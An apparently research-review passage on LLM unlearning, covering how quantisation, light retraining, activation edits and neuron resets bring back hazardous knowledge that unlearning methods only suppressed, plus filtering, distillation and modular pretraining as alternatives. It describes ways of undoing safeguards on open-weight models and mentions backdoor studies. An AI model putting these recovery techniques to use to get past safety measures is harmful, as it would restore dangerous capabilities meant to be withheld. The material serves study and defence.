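Quantising a model to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for each weight in a group. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.075 and 0.075, so the available values are 0.01 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0262 to 0.0241, both round to 0.025, and quantisation erases the change. If this happens to enough of the weights, the compressed unlearned model is nearly the same as the compressed original. At 8 bits the available values are about 0.0006 apart, and the change would survive.

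In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that include some protection for knowledge the model should keep. At full precision, the unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After quantisation to 4 bits, the average rose to 83%.

Feng and colleagues' objection about re-teaching doesn't apply here, because rounding the weights adds no information about the forgotten text, so the recovered knowledge must already have been in the unlearned model. The 83% may still include answers that a model could give without having been trained on the text. The experiments used the MUSE benchmark. In BLADE's tests on MUSE, the retain-only models scored 0.30 on questions about the forgotten books and 0.32 on questions about the forgotten news.

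Quantisation makes it harder for a model to forget facts without losing general competence. A retain loss and small training steps protect other abilities by keeping the weights close to their original values, but the rounding in quantisation erases small changes. Larger changes would survive but do more damage to those abilities. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues suggest making large changes only in the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set.

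Resistance to relearning may not carry over to quantisation. MCU works through directions in which the activations vary little, and some of the weight changes behind them may be small enough to disappear in rounding. Xiao and colleagues didn't test MCU against quantisation and list it as future work. A developer who plans to release a 4-bit model can compress it first and run the forgetting tests on the compressed version. If the developer releases the full weights, users choose how to compress them, so the tests would also have to cover the common compression formats.

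## What is left inside the model

Further training and compression reveal leftover knowledge only if it shows up again in the model's answers. Someone with the weights can also look for it directly in the network's activations as it processes a question.

### Ways of looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a text from a model's activations on it. Suppose researchers train a probe to predict birthplaces from activations on questions about authors. If it works on authors left out of its training data, the activations must carry information about birthplace. For TOFU's authors, that information could come from the surname, so the result is evidence of surviving knowledge only if the same probe does worse on a retain-only model. Even then, the later layers may not use the information. A failed probe proves even less, because the fact may be in another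 layer or in a form a linear classifier can't detect.

Researchers can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer option. This avoids a problem with the usual multiple-choice test, where a model that has become bad at picking letters will fail even if it still has the knowledge. The method requires access to the probabilities but no further training, so it can't teach the model anything. However, a correct answer may be more probable just because it is better phrased, so chance accuracy may be too low a baseline.

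Researchers can also change something inside the network and check whether the forgotten answers return. For example, they can restore selected weights or activations to their values from before unlearning. Restoring all the weights would prove nothing because it would put the facts back, so the restored part must be too small or too general to contain them.

Switching parts off has a different problem, because a part can matter even if little changes without it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes neurons that detect whether a statement is true but do nothing in the intact model, or work against its verdict. When the researchers switched off the main neuron behind the verdict, these other neurons began to contribute to it.

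Random changes can also ruin a model's answers, so an intervention needs to be compared with them. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this comparison in models that fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers suppressed directions in the activations that seemed to be linked to the forget set. At one strength, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell to 26.8%, compared with 32.4% for random directions, so the selected directions had a larger effect. They also lowered the MMLU score by another 1.9 points. But with either kind of direction, the model gave an empty response to at least 90 of 100 cybersecurity prompts, so a score near guessing level can come from a model that has almost stopped producing text.

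### Fast suppression and slow drift

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's behaviour and activations through a long fine-tuning run. They used an artificial grammar so that they knew exactly what the model had to represent. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, and in each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair, which produces 16 tokens. The main experiment had 24 symbols, and at each level a symbol could turn into any of six pairs. These six pairs are synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol, and no pair stands for more than one symbol.

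This grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵ sequences, or about 11 trillion. Pretraining used 128 million sequences, so a transformer with 12.6 million parameters had to learn the rules to do well. Luo and colleagues then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and continued ordinary training on sequences made with the rest. This training added no new rules and did not explicitly penalize using the deleted ones.

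The share of deleted rules in the sequences the model generated soon fell from one half to nearly zero, first at the bottom of the tree and last at the top. Each level took about 1.7 times as long as the level below it.

The activations hardly changed during this time. Luo and colleagues replaced part of a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's activations on the two versions. Their similarity stayed close to 1, so the model still treated the deleted pair as equivalent to the permitted ones. The similarity began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the model could also use deleted rules in the earlier part of a sequence to predict the last token almost as well as is theoretically possible, much as a person can understand an old-fashioned word without using it.

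Luo and colleagues propose dividing each training update into an average part, which reflects what all the training data have in common, and a random part, which depends on which sequences are in the batch. The average part quickly makes the deleted rules less likely in the output but has no systematic effect on how the model represents them. Only the random parts wear down the representation, and they do so slowly because they partly cancel out.

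This explanation makes a prediction that they could test. Their optimiser, Adam, makes each update about as large as the learning rate η. After t updates in a constant direction, a weight has moved about ηt, and after t updates in random directions it has moved about η√t. To move a weight by a distance d therefore takes about

d/η updates in a constant direction, or (d/η)² in random directions.

If the learning rate triples, the behaviour should disappear three times as fast and the representation nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, and the results fit both predictions.

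A second test changed the loss to ignore any wrong token that was already about 3,000 times less likely than the most likely one. This removed the average push against the deleted rules once the model had largely stopped using them. The suppression levelled off, but the representation declined on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decline.

They also pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values. The model stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly, but when the pull was strong enough, the representation lasted the whole run. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls the weights towards zero, made the representation disappear sooner.

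This is a problem for unlearning, because keeping the weights close to their original values is also a common way to protect general competence. In this experiment, it preserved the knowledge that the model had stopped showing. Waiting for random drift to remove that knowledge is not a solution either, since drift is untargeted and would presumably erode anything else that the training data don't exercise.

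The surviving representation helped the model relearn. When Luo and colleagues trained the model on the full grammar again, it relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them. Once the representation was gone, only the top level kept this advantage. Slower relearning does not prove that the rules were removed, because relearning slowed even while a probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly. Longer fine-tuning had made those rules even less probable, and reversing that took more steps. These relearning results come from a single run.

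Luo and colleagues found a similar but less pronounced effect in natural language. They pretrained an eight-layer transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its ability to distinguish coherent French from scrambled French began to fade only after about 100. The same happened with English and Turkish. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use particular code formatting, this gap appeared only in some cases.

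None of these experiments used an unlearning method or tried to remove individual facts. Gradient ascent increases the model's loss on the forget set and can change the weights much more drastically than ordinary fine-tuning, so the two timescales may not apply to it. The experiments do explain how a model can stop showing an ability long before it loses it, even when the training isn't designed to hide that ability.

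### How unlearned models withhold answers

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from which various unlearning methods were supposed to have removed the knowledge behind WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They studied the neurons in the feed-forward layers. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how active the neuron is, to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Researchers can therefore study which words a neuron makes more likely, as well as which texts activate it.

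Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that some of the 23 checkpoints scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of full answers, Ifeng reports, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Some of those questions may be answerable from their wording alone, even by a model that was never trained on the subject. A comparison with such a model would show how much of the 14-checkpoint result is due to surviving knowledge.

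Ifeng describes two ways the checkpoints hid answers. In the first, text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's internal computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. According to Ifeng, the methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way.

An informal research note from 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had already described something similar. It found that RMU works mostly by adding a lot of "junk" to the running total between layers when the text is about a hazardous subject. Removing the junk mostly restored coherent writing. Coherent writing can still be wrong, so this result alone doesn't show how many facts had survived.

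The newer study has more direct evidence about the facts. Unlearning had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed only this shift for two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%, Ifeng reports. A single direction shared by all the questions can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of them, so if Ifeng's figures are right, most of those answers must still have been in the weights.

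The second way of hiding answers is to block them near the output. In checkpoints made with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the correct answer seems to emerge in the middle layers before later layers suppress it. Ifeng reports that neurons that respond to all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times more active, and sometimes hundreds of times more active with TAR. When Shone and Dunlap reset a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons in some of the checkpoints to their state before unlearning, some of the suppressed answers ranked first again.

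Resetting neurons copies something from the original model, so it could in principle bring back the facts themselves, but that seems unlikely with so few neurons. In their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to Ifeng.

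The companion piece also suggests that real removal tends to damage other knowledge because unrelated facts can share neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A method that weakened this neuron to remove the first fact could also weaken the second. Suppressing an answer near the output does not require separating the two facts.

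Small models seem to develop suppressing neurons as well. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, made 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 forget facts about celebrities. They calculated each neuron's influence on a correct answer as

influence = activation × gradient of the answer's probability,

where the gradient measures how much the probability would change if the activation rose slightly. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.03 has an influence of 0.06 and supports the answer. If the gradient is −0.03, the neuron works against it.

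Removing a fact should weaken the influence of the neurons that support the answer. Yang and colleagues found that most methods weakened this influence much less than they strengthened the influence of neurons that suppress the answer. They call the neurons responsible for this increase in suppression spurious unlearning neurons. The supporting neurons are still there, and later training can make the answer reappear by weakening the suppressing ones.

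Some of this pattern may come from the measure. When a neuron raises the score of an answer's first token, the effect on that token's probability p is proportional to p(1 − p). If unlearning lowers p from 0.99 to 0.5, a neuron that hasn't changed can therefore seem 25 times as influential. This would exaggerate the growth in negative influence and hide a decline in positive influence. Measuring influence on the score instead of the probability would largely avoid this.

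A method based on this account worked, which is a better reason to believe it. SSIUU adds a penalty that keeps the negative influences from growing, so the training has to weaken the positive ones. Yang and colleagues built it on gradient difference, then trained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. Llama answered 14.8% of these correctly with SSIUU and 48.1% with plain gradient difference. It also answered more of the facts it was meant to retain, 84.7% against 81.0%. Qwen answered 4.8% of the forgotten facts and 75.9% of the retained ones correctly with SSIUU, against 27.8% and 62.1% with plain gradient difference.

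NPO's recovery score on Llama, 18.3%, was close to SSIUU's, but NPO retained less. Both scores are below the 33% that Yang and colleagues treat as guessing level, presumably because the test covers only questions that the unlearned models had got wrong. The scores are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how much knowledge was left.

Suppression may also affect how a model processes the question. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) removed one token of a question at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. They treated the tokens whose removal lowered it most as the question's key tokens. They checked whether these key tokens stayed largely the same after unlearning, using six unlearning methods on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

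On questions about news articles, the key tokens stayed largely the same after unlearning in 69.6% of cases where the model still answered correctly, but in only 35.4% of cases where it had forgotten the answer. The gap was smaller for questions about the Harry Potter books (49.6% and 28.2%) and smaller still for WMDP's biology questions (24.3% and 18.0%). Qingjie Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on key words. But once the model has forgotten an answer, it gives a different one, which may depend on different words, so the loss of focus could be a result of forgetting as easily as its cause.

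Their second experiment is a better test of cause. Prompts that emphasised the original key words recovered an average of 51.2% of the news answers, compared with 33.8% for another recovery method. The weights didn't change, and the emphasised words all came from the question or were plain question words. But finding the key words requires the model as it was before unlearning, which an ordinary user doesn't have. The researchers also tried many combinations of words for each question, which raises the odds of a correct answer by luck.

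### Whether a readable trace is usable knowledge

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to detect knowledge in a model without asking for an answer. They gave the model a question that names its subject and the same question without the name, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. If the model has learned about the subject, they expect these differences to point in similar directions across many questions. If it hasn't, they expect the directions to scatter, a pattern they call activation fragmentation.

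One comparison used 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about TOFU's invented authors, on ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that had never trained on TOFU. The measure that best separated the two sets of questions runs from 0 to 1. TOFU scored higher on it in all ten models, by 0.69 on average. However, the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while TOFU has only 20 questions about each author, so 100 questions must cover at least five people. Some of the scatter could therefore come from the variety of subjects. Measuring the same TOFU questions before and after teaching a model about the authors would settle whether it does.

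After unlearning, the fragmentation of a model's activations modestly predicted whether knowledge could be recovered. Attacks that put examples in the prompt recovered less knowledge from models with more fragmented activations, with a rank correlation of −0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. The relationship could reverse for other kinds of attack, so a developer can't treat one fragmentation score as a general measure of safety.

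Two sets of experiments give good reason to take internal traces seriously, because they show the network using the deleted information or needing only a small change to use it. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the model still used the deleted rules to make predictions, and it relearned most of them faster than a new model could learn them. In Shone and Dunlap's, removing a single shift in the activations was enough to make correct answers rank first again.

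Other traces have no such effect. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by pushing the activations along a direction taken from a probe. This worked no better than pushing along random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, so the choice of direction was at least part of the problem. The study concerns backdoors, but a probe for forgotten facts could fail in the same way, by finding a pattern that accompanies the knowledge but plays no part in producing the answer.

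A trace may also come from the unlearning itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow subject biases its activations strongly enough to reveal the subject. Most unlearning is narrow training of this kind, so signs of cybersecurity in an unlearned model may show only that it was trained to forget cybersecurity. A method that scrambles activations on a topic only works if the model still recognises that topic, which it could do without retaining any hazardous facts.

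Whether a trace matters depends on what it lets someone recover. If it identifies only the subject, it may do little harm, although a person who asked for erasure might object to a model that still singles out their name. If a test can use the trace to tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and does so more accurately than on a model that never learned them, the knowledge has survived in a form that someone with the weights might exploit. A retain-only model makes that comparison possible for facts taught in fine-tuning, but for facts from pretraining, Adar Peleg and colleagues write that there is "no true oracle" for what a model has learned.

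## Whether dangerous knowledge can be removed for safety

Removing dangerous knowledge matters most for models that anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can screen questions and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies, and users can run the model without these protections and train away its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning have consistently undone existing safeguards. If the model lacked the dangerous knowledge, users who trained away its refusals would get only guesses.

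### What WMDP measures

Li and colleagues built WMDP so that researchers could test removal without publishing dangerous information. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. The cyberattack questions, for example, cover separate parts of an attack instead of a complete one. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed any that experts considered sensitive. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while later work, such as *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, 2026), reports 3,668.

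Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions as a private test. Two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a fair proxy for more dangerous facts. The questions don't measure the ability to build a weapon, and the researchers note that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

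Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge. CUT, the forerunner of RMU, brought both models close to that level:

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

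Two further tests suggested that the knowledge was gone. Linear probes on the unlearned models did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that get past refusals failed on the unlearned Yi-34B. It still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, whereas the original model gave the answer in under 50. But the search covered only one question from each subject, and a failed probe is weak evidence that knowledge is absent.

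If nobody has trained a model to do badly on a subject, it is reasonable to infer from a low score that the model lacks the knowledge. Unlearning does train the model to do badly, so a low score afterward is much weaker evidence.

A score of 25% is also lower than one would expect from a capable model that lacked knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% on the biology questions. A model could use such cues without any knowledge of hazardous biology, so a fall to 25% may mean that it no longer handles these questions normally. To reduce the effect of these cues, the researchers used a subset of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second test, with 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer separately, without the other options present.

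### Twelve methods under TRIAGE

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) examined what twelve unlearning methods changed inside a model. For each weight, they averaged the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts. A high value means the model's predictions on those texts are sensitive to that weight. They measured how much unlearning shifted these values for hazardous texts, harmless texts from the same fields and general Wikipedia articles. Ideally, the shift is large for the hazardous texts and small for the other two.

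They also tested the models' answers and then retrained most of the models to see how much accuracy returned. For the harmless related subjects, they used the virology, college biology and computer security questions from MMLU. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP:

| Method | Loss of accuracy on hazardous subjects, % of original | Loss on related harmless subjects, % of original | Percentage points regained on hazardous subjects after retraining |
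|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, Obliviate, RSV | −0.5 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.6 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| NPO, SimNPO, direct preference optimisation | 9.3 to 32.0 | 6.6 to 22.9 | at least 5.9 |
| RMU | 48.4 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9 | 49.2 | 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 55.1 to 58.9 | 57.4 to 59.0 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

ATU, Obliviate and RSV barely changed the model. It still answered the hazardous questions as well as before, and the sensitivities shifted by less than 1% on all three kinds of text. The methods in the last row left the model guessing on both hazardous and harmless subjects, and badly damaged its ability to predict ordinary text. Retraining then produced almost no gain in either group, because the first three methods had removed nothing and the others had made the model collapse. A small gain after retraining is therefore a good sign only if the model first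 forgot the target knowledge and kept its other abilities.

RMU and Adaptive RMU avoided a general collapse, but the hazardous knowledge came back. The models in the last row lost 55% to 59% of their accuracy and fell to chance level, so the original model must have scored roughly 56% to 61%. RMU therefore removed about 27 to 29 points, and retraining restored 27.4. Some of that recovery could be new learning, since the comparison lacks a model that was never trained on the material.

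Tian and Zhou offer better evidence that the knowledge had survived. They took a Zephyr-7B model that had been unlearned with RMU and trained it on only ten examples from the forget set. Its accuracy on the biology questions rose to 48.4%, compared with 64.6% for the original model. Ten examples could hardly have taught it the answers to so many questions. During unlearning, Tian and Zhou's own method disturbs the parts of the network most involved in hazardous text, so that the forgetting has to withstand small changes. They report that it held up better than RMU, NPO and the other methods they tested.

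These categories describe particular trained models, and the same method can behave differently on other models. RMU hardly changed Qwen3-32B. The sensitivity measure also can't show whether knowledge has been removed. With direct preference optimisation, sensitivities shifted by 17.8% on harmless related texts and 7.6% on hazardous ones, yet accuracy on the harmless subjects fell by only 6.6%. Across the twelve methods, the selectivity of the internal change had almost no correlation with the selectivity of the forgetting. The measure can help identify models that have barely changed or have collapsed, but it can't replace a retraining test.

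### What carries over from invented authors

Experiments with TOFU's invented authors are a reasonable guide to how unlearning can fail on hazardous subjects. With either kind of material, a model can pass a test with clean queries and still hold recoverable knowledge, and unlearning can damage closely related knowledge. TOFU scores are a much weaker guide to how well unlearning will work on hazardous subjects.

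Hazardous knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that it is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Ataee and Triantafillou found that most unlearning runs on TOFU hardly shifted the sensitivities of the Llama and Zephyr models. They think these runs may still have succeeded, since undoing a short fine-tuning run may take little change. On WMDP, however, the three methods that produced such small shifts had failed to remove anything.

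TOFU's forget set also contains every example that taught the model the facts it should forget. For hazardous biology, the developer has only a sample of the relevant papers but wants the model to forget the whole subject, including facts the sample doesn't mention. Other text may have taught the model the same facts, or enough related science to work them out.

The hardest problem in removing dangerous knowledge may be that it overlaps with useful knowledge. When Ataee and Triantafillou used NPO to make Llama-3.1-8B forget the Harry Potter books, sensitivities shifted by 13.29% on the target text and only 0.03% on related text. When they used the same method and model on hazardous subjects, the shifts were 6.06% on the target text and 12.24% on related text. A fictional world is fairly self-contained, while dangerous virology shares its vocabulary and principles with ordinary medicine. In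 cybersecurity, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn hazardous chemistry because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

A method that fails on TOFU may still suppress hazardous knowledge. RMU did poorly on individual facts about authors but much better at suppressing whole subjects, at least until someone retrained the model. So evidence about hazardous knowledge has to come from tests on comparable subjects.

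### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

One alternative is to discard the weights that held the knowledge and train a new model by distillation. The new model (the student) learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of the existing one (the teacher). If the teacher has unlearned a subject well enough that its outputs contain no information about it, the student can't learn the subject from them.

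Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with a 100-million-parameter model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. They made it forget Korean, then distilled it into a randomly initialised model of the same size. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on English. They got similar results when they made a model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

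Distilling from a worse teacher produces a worse student. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher correctly answered 62% of addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget. A teacher trained to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%. Distillation made the RMU model more resistant, but still less resistant than the model distilled from the other teacher.

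Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The starting weights for the repair are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights,

where α sets the extent of the damage and β the strength of the noise. With α at zero, nothing changes, and with both at 1, the student starts from scratch. More damage gave more resistance to relearning but needed a longer repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained only on filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

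UNDO's advantage was smaller for hazardous knowledge. It made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning WMDP material, but the model's MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, as it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The subject may also matter, since Korean made up half of the small model's training data and is easy to tell apart from English, whereas hazardous biology is a small part of a web-scale dataset and is hard to separate from other science.

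### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer who trains a model from scratch can leave the dangerous material out. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens of text. A language model compiled a list of key terms from WMDP's biology papers, and the strong version of the filter removed every document with at least two of them, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a text classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The classifier increased training computation by less than 1%.

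The filtered models showed no clear loss on common-sense and reading tests or on MMLU without its biology-related topics. They scored at chance level on hazardous biology questions where a model rates each answer separately, and did worse than that on ordinary multiple choice. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles activations on harmful text, lowered the multiple-choice scores further.

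When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on papers about hazardous subjects, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores at all. A firm that downloads a filtered model and adapts it for its own use is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

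Ten thousand steps is not much for a deliberate attacker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such training run takes about ten hours on a data-centre chip and costs about $50. This estimate assumes that the attacker already has the training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the extra computation is a weak barrier, but expect suitable data to be harder to get. Creating WMDP and its datasets cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

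Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data lowered performance on those proteins, especially in the larger models, but had little effect on performance on other proteins. Further training on the excluded viral families restored the lost performance. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the most expensive ability they tried to restore cost $47 to $79 in computing time. They describe filtering the training data as moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and the relevant data, and they consider protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

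Other work from 2026 tries to make filtering more precise or longer-lasting. Removing whole documents also removes useful text, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add active suppression to filtering. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they applied one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many million tokens of medical papers it took for each model to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

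| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, relearning took about 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with filtering alone. The loss on general text was only 0.01 above that of the unfiltered model, which is surprisingly small for gradient ascent, since it tends to ruin finished models. The ordinary training between the steps may repair the damage. The loss on correct answers to biology questions rose more, by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering alone and 1.01 for token filtering.

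The protection is still small in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the about 20 billion used to pretrain the largest model. A test of knowledge might show stronger protection than this measure does, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style. On medical questions, the suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones after a much longer attack, though by then they were no more resistant than the token-filtered models.

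### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering gives the developer only a model without the knowledge. A hospital or a security team might need one that has it, and a second pretraining run is expensive. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead controls which weights learn from which text, so the developer can later delete the weights that hold a particular subject.

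*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor called GRAM. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules are on and always learn from it, while the shared weights learn from it only some of the time. The modules for other subjects stay off. Switching off the virology modules after training removes most of what the model learned about virology.

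The main GRAM experiments used models of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With a module switched off, the model was about as weak on that subject as one trained on filtered data, and it kept nearly all of its general ability. Retraining on about half a million tokens restored roughly as much of the removed knowledge as it did in the filtered models, but it reversed most of the effect of an ordinary unlearning method. One training run provided all five combinations tested, whereas filtering would have required five runs. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and with both methods the removed subjects became harder to recover as the models grew.

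GRAM's advantage was clearest when the training data was only partly labelled. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the difficulty of labelling so much text well as a critical problem for filtering. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, GRAM left as much knowledge as 60% of normal training would produce, compared with 85% for filtering. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts too. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same principle to unwanted behaviour learned in reinforcement learning.

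A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, or keep the model private and switch them on for approved users. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when dangerous and useful knowledge overlap heavily. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation. Like filtering, the method is only available to someone who controls pretraining. A developer who starts from a downloaded model can use distillation, but needs computing power and a large amount of training text.

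### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, so it can complement filtering even though further training easily removes it. None of the defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

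O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model adds little danger if it only repeats what the user could find and read without it. This is convincing for a single fact in a single abstract, but less convincing for a capable model that can explain or combine many documents, which they didn't test. For a company that keeps its weights private, a model's ability to use documents it is given can even be useful, because the company could give approved users access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

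They also trained models on false documents about the dangerous subject, hoping that misinformation would be harder to undo than ignorance. This did not convincingly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores, possibly because the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general.

### What counts as removal in a safety argument

Those who see suppression as a useful layer of protection usually assume that users can only send questions to a company's model. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as one of several safeguards for this situation. The public would get the unlearned model, while approved virologists and security professionals could use the original. If customers can fine-tune the model through the company's service, the company can apply unlearning again before it serves the result. Suppression doesn't have to be perfect here, because the company has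 many chances to notice a user who needs hundreds of attempts to get an answer.

The opposing view is that suppression should not count as removal in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. One kind of safety case claims that the model cannot help with a dangerous task. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works that treat resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence for such a claim. A safety case for a model that regains the knowledge after training on ten examples lacks that evidence, whatever the model's WMDP score. This view assumes that someone can get the weights and retrain them, which is always possible once the developer has published them.

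Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) connect the two views in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* by asking what access each attacker has. They consider suppression sufficient against someone who casually asks for dangerous information, but not against someone who systematically searches for prompts that work. For hazardous knowledge, they conclude that only true forgetting is a meaningful defence, and that none of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves it.

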